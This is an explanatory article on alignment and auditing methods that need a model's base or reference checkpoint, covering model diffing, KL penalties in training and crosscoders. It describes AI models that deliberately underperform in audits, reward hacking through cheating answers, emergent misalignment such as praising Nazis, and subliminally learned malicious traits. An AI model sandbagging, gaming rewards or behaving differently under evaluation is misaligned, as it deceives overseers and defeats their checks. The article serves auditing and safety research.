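# Safety methods that need the base model, and what happens when it is withheld

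## Base models, reference models and what an auditor compares

A base model is a large language model that has finished pretraining but has not yet been trained as an assistant. In pretraining, the first phase of training, the model learns to predict the next word across trillions of words of text. Developers then train it with instructions, human preferences and reinforcement learning to produce a post-trained model, the kind most people use through a chatbot.

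Many methods for aligning, monitoring and auditing a language model compare it with an earlier version of itself, often the base model. Some developers publish that earlier version, some publish only the finished model, and some publish neither. How much a researcher can still do depends on which earlier version the method needs, and the word "base" doesn't reliably identify that version.

### One model from pretraining to release

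The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory, published the training history of its Olmo 3 models, which makes them convenient to follow. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe three stages of base training and three of post-training. Each stage leaves a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does. For the 32-billion-parameter model that became Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, the stages ran as follows (a token is a word or a fragment of one):

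| Stage | What the model trains on | Checkpoint it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly crawled text | "stage1" versions of Olmo-3-1125-32B |
| Mid-training | 100 billion selected tokens in each of two runs, then merged | "stage2" versions of the same |
| Long-context extension | 100 billion tokens, including very long documents | Olmo-3-1125-32B, the base model |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Example answers to imitate | Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct-SFT |
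| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | Pairs of better and worse answers | Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct-DPO |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) | Problems whose answers a program can check | Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the release |

Post-training takes much less time than base training, but its effects are large. For a sister model, Olmo 3 32B Think, the three base stages took about 47 days and everything afterwards took about nine. In Ai2's *Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct* model card, the score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rises from 12.7 after SFT to 35.2 after DPO and 67.8 after reinforcement learning. The safety score falls from 92.1 after SFT to 88.9 after DPO, then recovers slightly to 89.5. An outsider can trace this small drop to preference tuning only because Ai2 released the checkpoints from before and after that stage.

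### The same prompt before and after

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on post-training, compares how two related models respond to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, Meta's pretrained model, names George W. Bush and then keeps writing as if continuing a web page, mentioning Jeb Bush's governorship of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations and that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, which Ai2 made by post-training that base model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

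Both models contain the fact. Lambert uses examples like this to develop an "elicitation" view of post-training, in which the later stages mostly draw out abilities from pretraining. If that is right, the difference between two checkpoints should be modest and fairly easy to interpret, which is roughly the assumption behind comparing them. Lambert expects the view to hold for light post-training and to fit less well as developers spend more of their computing budget on reinforcement learning, so the assumption is probably weakest for the most capable models.

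Post-training can also make knowledge harder to get out. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (Khalil and Mourad, 2026) describes an entry in a contest where a model must list every correct answer to a factual query, such as the countries that border a given country, without looking anything up. Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 0.6836 out of 1 in its base version and 0.5681 in its instruction-tuned version. The weights account for only part of that gap, because the two systems also used different prompts and different ways of choosing among candidate answers. When both versions used the same procedure, the instruction-tuned one scored 0.085 lower. The difference was 0.016 for Mistral Nemo and 0.000 for the older Gemma 2 27B. The size of the loss depends on the particular tuning run, so measuring it for a given model requires running both versions of that model.

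Comparing a base model fairly with its chat version takes care, because many base models have never seen the format that separates the user's turns from the assistant's. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) found that chat-formatted prompts made Qwen3-1.7B-Base produce gibberish. With plain prompts, the word "philosophy" appeared in under 9% of the base model's answers to introspective questions, against 34% for the chat version, but that comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of the format. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) has a cleaner design. It tested whether post-training had installed the mechanism behind a model's deference to a user's wrong answer, or whether the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B already had it. The study removed the phrase "I believe the answer is" from its prompts, since "I" and "you" have no settled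 meaning for a base model, and gave the same reworded prompts to both the base and instruction-tuned models.

### What an earlier checkpoint gives an auditor

Here, an auditor is anyone trying to find out whether a model has behaviours that its developer did not intend or did not disclose. Post-training is a natural place to look. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) notes that many safety-relevant behaviours emerge then, and cites work on sycophancy, scheming and broad misalignment from narrow training.

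Auditors usually test a model with an evaluation, which is a set of test prompts with a scoring rule. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) points out that an evaluation detects only what its designers set out to measure. Even a large set of tests can miss a hidden behaviour that appears in rare circumstances. Kocher and colleagues describe an exercise in which auditors examined five models, two of which deliberately underperformed at certain tasks. The auditors classified one of the five correctly.

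Comparing checkpoints, which researchers call model diffing, lets an auditor start without a guess about what is wrong. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) likens this to version control in software, where a reviewer reads only the lines that changed. Anthropic used the approach on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track how behaviours tied to the model's awareness of being tested developed during training. That comparison required checkpoints from the company's own training run.

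### Two meanings of "base"

Papers on model diffing usually call the two models they compare "base" and "fine-tuned", but the "base" has often already been post-trained. In one of the main tests in *Diff Mining*, Kocher and colleagues look for 52 false beliefs that other researchers had trained into Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Their comparison model is Llama 3.3 70B Instruct as Meta released it, a fully post-trained chat model. It is the right choice because it differs from the altered model only by the training that added the false beliefs. A better name for it is the "immediate parent", meaning the checkpoint from which a fine-tuned model was directly trained.

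Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, has the same ambiguity. Its documentation, *Model Cards*, tells uploaders to fill in a "base_model" field with whatever model they fine-tuned, and gives zephyr-7b-beta as the example. Zephyr is a chat model two training stages removed from its pretrained ancestor, Mistral-7B-v0.1, as the lineages in *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) show. Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct even has two different "bases", each correct in its own sense. In the source text of Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct*, the field names the DPO checkpoint, while the model's public page on Hugging Face displays the pretrained Olmo-3-1125-32B.

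The two senses lead to very different requirements for an auditor. Suppose a stranger trains Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct further and uploads the result. The auditor needs only the stranger's model and the released Instruct model to find out what the stranger did. But to find out what Ai2 itself did in post-training, the auditor needs to compare the Instruct model with the checkpoint that came before, which for post-training as a whole is the pretrained base. If Ai2 had withheld that base, the auditor could still check the stranger's training but not Ai2's post-training.

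A reference model is any checkpoint that another model is compared with. Lambert uses the term more narrowly, for the saved model used during reinforcement learning to keep the model being trained from diverging too far from it.

Using a reference from too early in training does some harm, though perhaps less than expected. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) covers 33 models that researchers trained on narrow subjects. Its detection method still worked when the reference was the pretrained base and the suspect was a fine-tuned chat model, even though the difference between them also included all of the ordinary chat training. According to the paper, this is because such narrow training leaves an unrealistically strong signal. Using a reference from too late in training is worse. If the developer's post-training introduced a behaviour, the released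 model has it and every fine-tune of that model most likely does too, so subtracting one from the other cancels out the behaviour the auditor is looking for.

### Mid-training and the blurred starting line

Even the pretrained base can be too late a reference point for an auditor, because it may already have been through mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and post-training that uses a smaller and more carefully selected body of text. The term has no standard definition, as *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) points out. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) groups its uses under better data, changes to the learning rate and longer documents.

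Some of that better data resembles post-training data. In Olmo 3's mid-training mix, 1.1% of the tokens came from the instruction examples of Ai2's earlier Tülu 3 and 5.0% from Flan, an older instruction collection. The mix also included worked reasoning traces. Ettinger and colleagues tested an intermediate version of the mix with and without this material. Adding it raised the base model's average benchmark score from 48.8 to 50.7 and its mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes much heavier use of such data, with long reasoning traces appearing in every phase of pretraining and making up most of the mid-training mix.

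Developers also differ on whether to train base models on chat formatting. Ai2 tried including the special tokens that mark the turns of a conversation, but the base model then consistently emitted them in its answers. This broke the scoring, and one arithmetic benchmark fell from 49.43 to 0, so Ai2 removed the tokens. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, describes its Qwen3.5-9B-Base as "pre-trained only" but did train the equivalent tokens, to make later fine-tuning more efficient.

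An auditor who starts the comparison from the published base will miss anything added during mid-training. An auditor of Olmo can start earlier, because Ai2 also released intermediate checkpoints from pretraining and mid-training, each labelled by stage. Few developers release these, and it is disputed whether some published "Base" checkpoints are free of post-training data.

### From text to weights

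An auditor may have a reference model without being able to look inside it. Four levels of access matter, and each lets the auditor see more than the one before.

At the lowest level, the auditor compares text, sending prompts to both models through an ordinary interface and studying the replies. This works on closed models and on models from different companies. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* uses this approach, with a language model proposing descriptions of how two sets of replies differ.

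An auditor can also compare logits, the scores that a model gives every possible next token before a formula called softmax turns them into probabilities. Unlike text, logits also show the tokens that the model nearly picked. Suppose the reply to a borderline request has only two possible first tokens, "Sorry" and "Sure". The reference model gives both a logit of 0, which softmax turns into 50% each. The post-trained model gives "Sorry" 2.2 and "Sure" 0, or about 90% and 10%. A handful of sampled replies might not reveal this shift, which the logits show immediately.

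The standard measure of how far apart two such distributions lie is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions P and Q over the same tokens x,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · ln[P(x) / Q(x)].

With the post-trained model as P and the reference as Q, the example gives 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368. Swapping P and Q gives 0.511, so the order matters. Two identical distributions give zero.

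Activations are the internal numbers a model computes, layer by layer, as it processes a text. They can differ between two checkpoints even where the outputs agree, so they may reveal a change that has not yet affected any answer. To read them, an auditor normally has to run the model or have the developer run it.

Access to the weights is the top level. Anyone who holds them can run the model and obtain its activations, logits and text, and can also train it further or subtract one checkpoint's weights from another's. Watch the Weights, one of the methods that *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) builds on, does that subtraction for each layer and extracts the main directions of change. An auditor can sometimes get the difference without subtracting, if the model was fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This efficient form of fine-tuning freezes the original weights and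 learns a small, simply structured addition to them. For a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix, which has about 16.8 million entries, a rank-16 LoRA addition is the product of a 4,096-by-16 matrix and a 16-by-4,096 matrix, which together have 131,072 entries. People often share only those small matrices, and an auditor who downloads them has the weight difference.

For most comparisons, the auditor needs the same level of access to both models. Full weights for the released model are little help to an activation method if the developer only answers questions about the earlier model in text. A helpful-only model, which has not been trained to refuse, cannot replace the base model either, because it is still post-trained.

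More access does not guarantee a better result, however. Kocher and colleagues used only logits and beat a leading activation-based method at identifying what a model had been fine-tuned on. There is not yet a fair ranking of weight-based and activation-based methods, because researchers have tested them on different tasks. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* notes that they have scored one leading weight-based method on catching individual suspicious inputs and its activation-based counterpart on describing a whole model.

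What a withheld checkpoint costs therefore has to be worked out method by method, with four questions:

1. Which earlier checkpoint does the method need?
2. Does it need that checkpoint's weights, activations, logits or only text?
3. Who has that access?
4. How much does the method lose without it?

Diff Mining needs logits from both a model and its reference, so whether an outsider can use it depends on which model serves as the reference. Qwen 3 32B is an example, because Ettinger and colleagues list its base model as unreleased. An auditor checking someone else's fine-tune of Qwen 3 32B can use the released model as the reference. Anyone can download that model, so the missing base doesn't affect the method. But checking Qwen's own post-training requires the pretrained base, which only Qwen has, so an outsider can't run the comparison without finding a substitute.

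## The KL penalty, which holds a model near a reference during training

Reinforcement learning raises the probability of answers that earn a high reward, but the reward only approximates what the developer wants. A reward model, a network trained to predict human ratings, may overrate flattering answers. A program that checks code may accept code that does nothing except pass its tests. Models often learn to exploit such flaws, a behavior researchers call reward hacking. As a precaution, many developers subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from a reference model, measured by KL divergence.

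### The objective and its optimum

For a prompt x, training looks for the model π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here y is an answer drawn from π, r(x, y) is its reward, π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best possible π. Write the objective as a sum over all possible answers, and add a Lagrange multiplier λ to make the probabilities sum to 1. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(y) is zero:

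r(y) − β · (ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. The optimum is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by reward. An answer that the reference never gives keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward.

For example, a prompt might have three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 3. At β = 1, the reweighted values are 0.6 · e⁰ = 0.60, 0.3 · e¹ = 0.82 and 0.1 · e³ = 2.01. Dividing each value by their sum, 3.42, gives the optimal probabilities. The table also shows the result for a stronger penalty, and for a second reference that already favours answer C.

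| | Answer A (reward 0) | Answer B (reward 1) | Answer C (reward 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reference | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Optimum at β = 5 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| Drifted reference | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Optimum at β = 5 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.94 |

Suppose answer C is a cheat that gets too high a reward, and the drifted reference comes from a run that had already learned to cheat. With a penalty of β = 5, the new model gives the cheat 16% of the time if trained against the original reference, and 71% if trained against the drifted one. Raising β further can only bring the 71% down towards 60%, the drifted reference's own rate. The problem would not show up in the training logs either, because they would record the KL divergence from the drifted reference, which is only 0.03 at β = 5, while the divergence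 from the original is 1.09.

The choice of reference matters even more when good and bad answers get the same reward. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) points out that answers with equal rewards keep the odds they had in the reference. If B is an honest solution, C is a cheat and a checker accepts both, then at every value of β the odds stay at three to one in favour of B with the original reference, and three to one in favour of C with the drifted one.

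### Which checkpoint developers use

The reference is usually the model that reinforcement learning starts from. In classic reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), this is the supervised fine-tuned model, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) and *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) describe. The pretrained base is the reference only when a developer skips supervised fine-tuning, as in the "zero RL" experiments of *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which start reinforcement learning directly from open base models. Papers on the penalty often call the reference "the base model" in either case.

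Some recipes replace the reference during training. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses one that resets it to the current model at every round. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, so in the example five rounds at β = 5 have the same optimum as one round at β = 1. But the two can differ in practice. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) found that resetting the reference scored about the same on the reward model as using a weaker fixed penalty, but significantly higher on the true reward. Anyone repeating such a recipe needs only its starting checkpoint, since the run itself produces the later references.

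To compute the penalty, a trainer needs the reference's probabilities for the answers the new model produces. Those answers change during training, so the trainer normally runs the reference throughout, which in practice requires its weights. With LoRA, running the reference takes little extra memory, because the trainer can recover it by switching off the small set of weights that LoRA adds.

### The reference in direct preference optimization

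Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. The reference is still there, inside the loss. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the steps, which begin by solving the optimum above for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · ln[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β · ln Z(x).

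A standard model of human preference says that the chance of someone preferring one answer to another depends on the difference between their rewards. Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels in the subtraction. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, that leaves the loss

−ln σ(β · ln[π(w)/π_ref(w)] − β · ln[π(l)/π_ref(l)]),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

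DPO rewards a change relative to the reference. Suppose the reference assigns probability 0.3 to the preferred answer and 0.6 to the rejected one, and training moves these to 0.5 and 0.4. At β = 1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.34. If the reference had already assigned 0.5 and 0.4, the same model's loss would be 0.69, and training would keep raising the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's.

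DPO needs less access to the reference model than reinforcement learning does. The preference pairs and the reference are fixed, so a trainer can compute the reference's probabilities once, store them and discard the reference. A developer could in principle share those probabilities without releasing the weights.

### Evidence from fine-tuning experiments

Much of the recent evidence that the penalty improves safety comes from fine-tuning models that are already aligned. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes how Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model they had fine-tuned to write insecure code also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

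Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether a company that sells fine-tuning could prevent it. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four sets of subtly harmful answers, with and without a KL penalty towards the original Instruct model. Another language model then judged the answers to 24 open-ended general questions, and to held-out questions from the subject the model had trained on. The figures are percentages of misaligned answers:

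| Training data | General questions, no penalty | General questions, KL penalty | Trained subject, no penalty | Trained subject, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.01 | 0.38 | 51.60 | 25.69 |
| Legal advice | 25.29 | 2.21 | 22.73 | 8.73 |
| Medical advice | 19.75 | 1.58 | 51.73 | 35.77 |
| Security advice | 26.25 | 2.04 | 16.83 | 6.57 |

The penalty removed more than 90% of the general misalignment in every case, although each figure comes from a single run. It also stopped the model from fully learning what the data taught, whether that was bad medical advice or something harmless. Kaczér and colleagues tested the effect on harmless data with algebra problems in which the symbols for the operations had swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's scores on the three swapped versions to between 30% and 38%, while with the penalty they stayed at 0%, 1% and 0%.

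On a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, the penalty did no harm, and the model scored 44.55% with it and 41.60% without it. The results on the two tasks probably differ because the reference is very confident about what a plus sign means, and the penalty is steepest where the new model contradicts a confident reference. In a small reinforcement learning test on school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66.33% to 87.66% with the penalty and to 90.66% without it.

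Overall, Kaczér and colleagues preferred to mix in about 5% of ordinary safe examples, chosen because deliberately misaligned models gave them a much lower probability than the aligned model did. They considered only defences that act during training, which ruled out Safe LoRA, a method that edits the weight change afterwards. By contrast, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven methods in *Selective Generalization* and found that simply mixing in alignment data was insufficient, while a KL penalty beat more sophisticated methods. They applied the penalty to a separate set of alignment examples, whereas Kaczér and colleagues applied it to the fine-tuning data itself, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Both groups found that the penalty reduces capability somewhat.

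Other experiments test the penalty against subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher's hidden trait from data that seem unrelated to it, such as lists of numbers. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, gave a teacher a malicious system prompt and trained a student on its number sequences. The student then gave malicious responses 29.55% of the time. A KL penalty cut this to 9.87% but lowered accuracy on the number task by 8.8 points, and a stronger one cut it to 3.57% but lowered accuracy by 12.3 points. A narrower penalty, which restricts movement only along a direction associated with the trait, cut the rate to 6.45% with almost no loss of accuracy. This narrower penalty requires knowing which trait to look for, and it still measures movement from the starting model.

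The timing of the penalty also affects how much it reduces the intended learning. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) held the penalty constant for the first of three passes through the data, then reduced it steadily to zero. Across five small models that learned mathematics from a teacher model with a favourite animal, the average rise in the probability of naming that animal fell from 3.32 to 0.85 percentage points. The average gain in mathematics barely changed, from 23.0 to 22.2 points, though Llama-3-8B lost 7.3 points. Penalties applied late in training worked less well.

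There are reasons not to rely too heavily on these results. Kaczér and colleagues cite Soligo and colleagues, who showed that misalignment returns after very little further training without the penalty. *Conditional misalignment* found that other common remedies, such as later training on harmless data, can leave a model that behaves well on ordinary questions but badly when a prompt resembles its training data. A KL penalty could have the same weakness, and 24 general questions might not expose it. Emergent misalignment may also be less common than the early results suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and stopping training early usually avoided it without a reference model.

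In all these fine-tuning experiments, the reference was the instruction-tuned model that training started from. The pretrained base would have been a worse reference, because the penalty would have pulled the model back towards its state before any safety training.

### Reasoning models often do without it

Many developers of reasoning models have weakened the penalty or dropped it. *DAPO* (2025), an influential open recipe, removed it on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it began. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (Pan, 2026) examined technical reports on 13 open-weight models with at least 100 billion parameters and found that four were trained without the penalty. TRL, a widely used training library, sets the penalty's coefficient to zero by default. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the penalty but describes weakening or omitting it in areas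 such as mathematics.

Trainers who keep the penalty often set it very low. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common value of β, and *LoongRL* (2025) uses 0.001. In the three-answer example, the optimum at β = 0.04 puts almost all the probability on answer C with either reference. Real runs stop well short of the optimum, so the starting model still matters, but at these settings the penalty itself probably does little to restrain a model that has found a way to cheat.

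Removing the KL penalty can harm training. *APO* (2025), which trained models that handle images as well as text, found that reasoning improved faster without the penalty, but performance later declined and scores on general benchmarks fell. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO, a standard algorithm, collapsed without the penalty when rewards were sparse. The reference in that experiment was a recent snapshot of the model being trained rather than a separate, earlier model, so the penalty was there for stability.

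### When reward errors have heavy tails

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that the penalty limits how far a model moves from the reference, but not in which direction. The penalty keeps cheating rare only if the reference rarely cheats and the divergence is small. If the reference cheats in one of every thousand answers, a divergence of 0.1 allows cheating in almost 4% of answers, and a divergence of 6.9 allows it in all of them.

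Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that for some rewards, even a vanishingly small divergence gives no protection. They treat the reward as the sum of true usefulness and an error. The outcome depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. The error's distribution is heavy-tailed if their probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

Suppose the reference produces an answer with a reward above t with probability 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed. A model could move 1% of its probability onto answers with rewards above 1,000. This would raise its average reward by about 10 or more, with a KL divergence from the reference of about 0.15. If it instead moved one part in 100,000 onto answers with rewards above a million, the average would rise at least as much, but the divergence would be only 0.0003. The model can reach any average reward with almost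 no penalty, and without becoming more useful, by moving smaller probabilities onto answers with higher rewards. If the probability were e⁻ᵗ, which is light-tailed, both moves would produce a divergence of about 10.

The theorem shows that such models exist, but Kwa and colleagues note that training need not find them. They also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of usefulness, weakening the penalty makes the optimal model more and more useful. In the two open reward models they tested, rewards looked light-tailed. A search for high-scoring gibberish also turned up little. Producing the best of these sequences 1% of the time would have led to a divergence of 13.35 from the reference but raised the average reward by only 0.026.

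The theorem doesn't apply to bounded rewards, including the pass-or-fail checks common in reasoning training. These checks still have the equal-reward problem described earlier, because a cheat that passes earns as much as an honest answer. It is also doubtful that errors and usefulness are independent in practice. Earlier work by Gao and colleagues found that true quality declines when a model optimizes too hard against a learned reward, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and usefulness are linked. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

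### When the reference only imitates people

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) raises a different objection. The reference is a language model, which predicts what people would write, and a model can stay close to that prediction without staying close to the people. For example, a trusted person might never take a certain action, while an uncertain imitator gives it a 1% chance. A model that matches the imitator exactly would take the action 1% of the time, so it would have zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person.

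Cohen and colleagues argue that capable models will find and use such gaps. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator should assign some probability to many behaviours, especially simple ones, and strategies that earn nearly the maximum reward tend to be simple. For an idealized imitator, they prove that once something unprecedented happens, a model can switch to a near-optimal strategy with a KL penalty that depends mainly on how simple the reward and the event are. Giving the imitator more training data raises that penalty only extremely slowly.

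Their experiment used Mixtral, an open pretrained model, as the reference. They trained a copy to play a teacher chatting with a student, and rewarded it for how positive the student's replies sounded. They capped the total divergence over each conversation at 10 or 20. A cap of 10 allows behaviour that the reference would show about once in 22,000 conversations. With the cap at 20, the teacher learned to say nothing, because silence from the student safely earned a neutral score. Switching to silence used up much of the allowed divergence early on, but staying silent added little, because an imitator predicts more silence after a silent conversation. A language model judge preferred the untrained teacher 88.7% of the time over the one trained with the cap at 20.

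A silent teacher is a mild failure, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment supports only part of their argument. It doesn't show that high-reward strategies are simple in general, and the theorem concerns a form of reasoning that no computer can carry out. Developers also usually anchor to a supervised fine-tuned model, which has a narrower range of behaviour than Mixtral's pretrained base. This might shrink the gaps without closing them, because supervised fine-tuning is imitation too. Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure, but nobody yet knows how to build one efficiently. They still prefer KL divergence to the obvious alternative, total variation distance, because a finite KL divergence at least guarantees that anything impossible under the reference stays impossible.

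### Who loses the reference

As with model diffing, people who fine-tune a released model already have the right reference, so withholding the base doesn't affect them. For a closed model, the company that runs the fine-tuning service has the reference, and customers depend on the company to apply the penalty.

People who want to redo the post-training, by contrast, need the pretrained base, because they would make their own reference by supervised fine-tuning it. If they started from the released model instead, their reference would include whatever that model had learned in the developer's post-training, as with the drifted reference in the example.

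Anyone measuring how far post-training moved a model also needs the earlier checkpoint. For reinforcement learning alone, that is usually a supervised fine-tuned or DPO model, not the base. Ettinger and colleagues report that divergence from the reference grew steadily while they trained their 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model. A developer can track this divergence in its own logs, but an outsider can measure the total change only if the developer releases the starting checkpoint.

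## Comparing internal activations with crosscoders and the activation difference lens

KL divergence measures how far a model's outputs have moved, but it doesn't show what the model has learned. Researchers look for that in the model's activations. Each layer produces thousands of these numbers for every token, and a single one rarely means much, so they have to be translated into something a person can read. A crosscoder learns one dictionary of concepts for two checkpoints and picks out the concepts that only one of them uses. The activation difference lens is cruder but needs less compute. It averages the difference between the two checkpoints' activations and translates the result into words.

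### How a crosscoder works

Language models appear to represent each concept as a direction in the space of activations, and they fit in more concepts than the space has dimensions by letting the directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to untangle them. It rewrites each activation as the sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. These entries, or features, often correspond to recognizable concepts. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, extended the method so that one dictionary could describe two models at once. For models A and B, it works as follows:

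1. Run both models on the same text and record their activations at the same layer, x_A and x_B, for every token.
2. Feed both into an encoder, which gives each feature i a strength f_i. On any one token, most strengths are zero.
3. Reconstruct each model's activations from those strengths. Feature i has a direction a_i in model A and a separate direction b_i in model B. The reconstruction x̂_A is the sum of f_i · a_i over all features, plus a constant, and x̂_B is the same with b_i.
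4. Train the encoder and both sets of directions to minimize a loss, averaged over many tokens.
5. Compare the lengths of each feature's two directions. If they are similar, the models share the feature. If one is close to zero, the feature appears to belong only to the other model.

The loss is

‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖² + λ · Σ f_i · (‖a_i‖ + ‖b_i‖).

The first two terms penalize reconstruction errors. The last term, scaled by λ, is a sparsity penalty that keeps the number of active features small.

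Because the penalty adds the two lengths separately, it tends to push small ones to zero. Suppose a feature has length 1 in model B. Giving it a length of 0.1 in model A adds 0.1 to the penalty. If the penalty were instead the length of both directions joined into one vector, the same change would add only about 0.005, and few features would end up specific to one model.

### Features that only look new

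The same pressure can produce false discoveries. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B. They counted a feature as chat-only if its base direction was less than about a fifth as long as its chat direction. Most of the 3,176 features that met this test were also in the base model, so chat training had not added them.

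One cause is what Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes 1 unit to the chat model's activations and 0.4 units to the base model's, with a feature strength of 1 and λ at 0.8. The best length for each direction minimizes (contribution − length)² + 0.8 · length. This length is the contribution minus 0.4, so the chat direction gets a length of 0.6 and the base direction gets zero. The concept then looks new to the chat model, although the base model already has it at 40% of the chat model's strength.

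The other cause is latent decoupling, a kind of duplication. When both models have a concept, the crosscoder can represent it with one shared feature of length 1 in each model, or with two features, one with length 1 only in the chat model and the other with length 1 only in the base model. The penalty is 2 either way, so it doesn't favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, in which a chat-only and a base-only feature pointed in exactly the same direction.

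They developed a check called latent scaling to detect both problems. For each chat-only feature, it finds the multiple of the chat direction that best fits the base model's activations, then the multiple that best fits the chat model's. The ratio of the first multiple to the second is near 0 for a feature specific to the chat model and near 1 for one that both models have equally. In the shrinkage example it is 0.4. Repeating the check on the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base activations, and then on the reconstruction error, separates the two causes, because a duplicated concept shows up in the reconstruction and a shrunken one in the error.

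They corrected this by replacing the length penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that ranks all the feature strengths in a batch of text, scaled by the lengths of the directions, and keeps only the highest, an average of 100 per token in this study. A small base direction no longer adds to the loss, so training doesn't push it to zero. The rule also discourages duplicates, because two features take up two of the limited places where one shared feature would take up one. With this rule, most of the features that looked chat-only passed the check. Minder and colleagues saw similar effects in chat models from the Llama 3 family and in models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning and medical knowledge.

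### What chat training changed in Gemma 2

Many of the corrected chat-only features were easy to interpret. Several responded to different reasons for refusing a request, such as harmful instructions or stereotypes. One responded to false statements by the user, and another to personal questions. The personal-question feature had an activation of 57.1 on "When were you scared?" but only 15.7 on "When are people scared?"

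Minder and colleagues also tested whether the features affected behaviour. They added the contributions of selected features to the base model's activations, ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result, and measured the KL divergence between this hybrid's predictions and the chat model's. Adding all the features reduced the divergence by 59% over full responses and by 78% over roughly the first ten tokens. On those early tokens, the more chat-specific half of the top 3,176 features reduced it by 50%, and the other half by only 6%. In the original crosscoder, ranking features by length did not identify the important ones at all.

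But the dictionary is far from complete. Over full responses, the part of the activations the crosscoder failed to reconstruct carried at least as much of the difference in behaviour as the features did. About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation, probably in part because the base model is unfamiliar with the chat format. A crosscoder also can't distinguish a concept the model learned in chat training from an old one it now uses in new situations.

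This study required the pretrained base model. It examined everything Google did to turn the base into a chat model, and the crosscoder learned from pairs of activations, one from each model. Latent scaling and the hybrid test also used the base model's activations. With only the chat model, a researcher could still train an ordinary sparse autoencoder and might find features for refusal, but could not tell whether chat training had introduced them.

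### The activation difference lens

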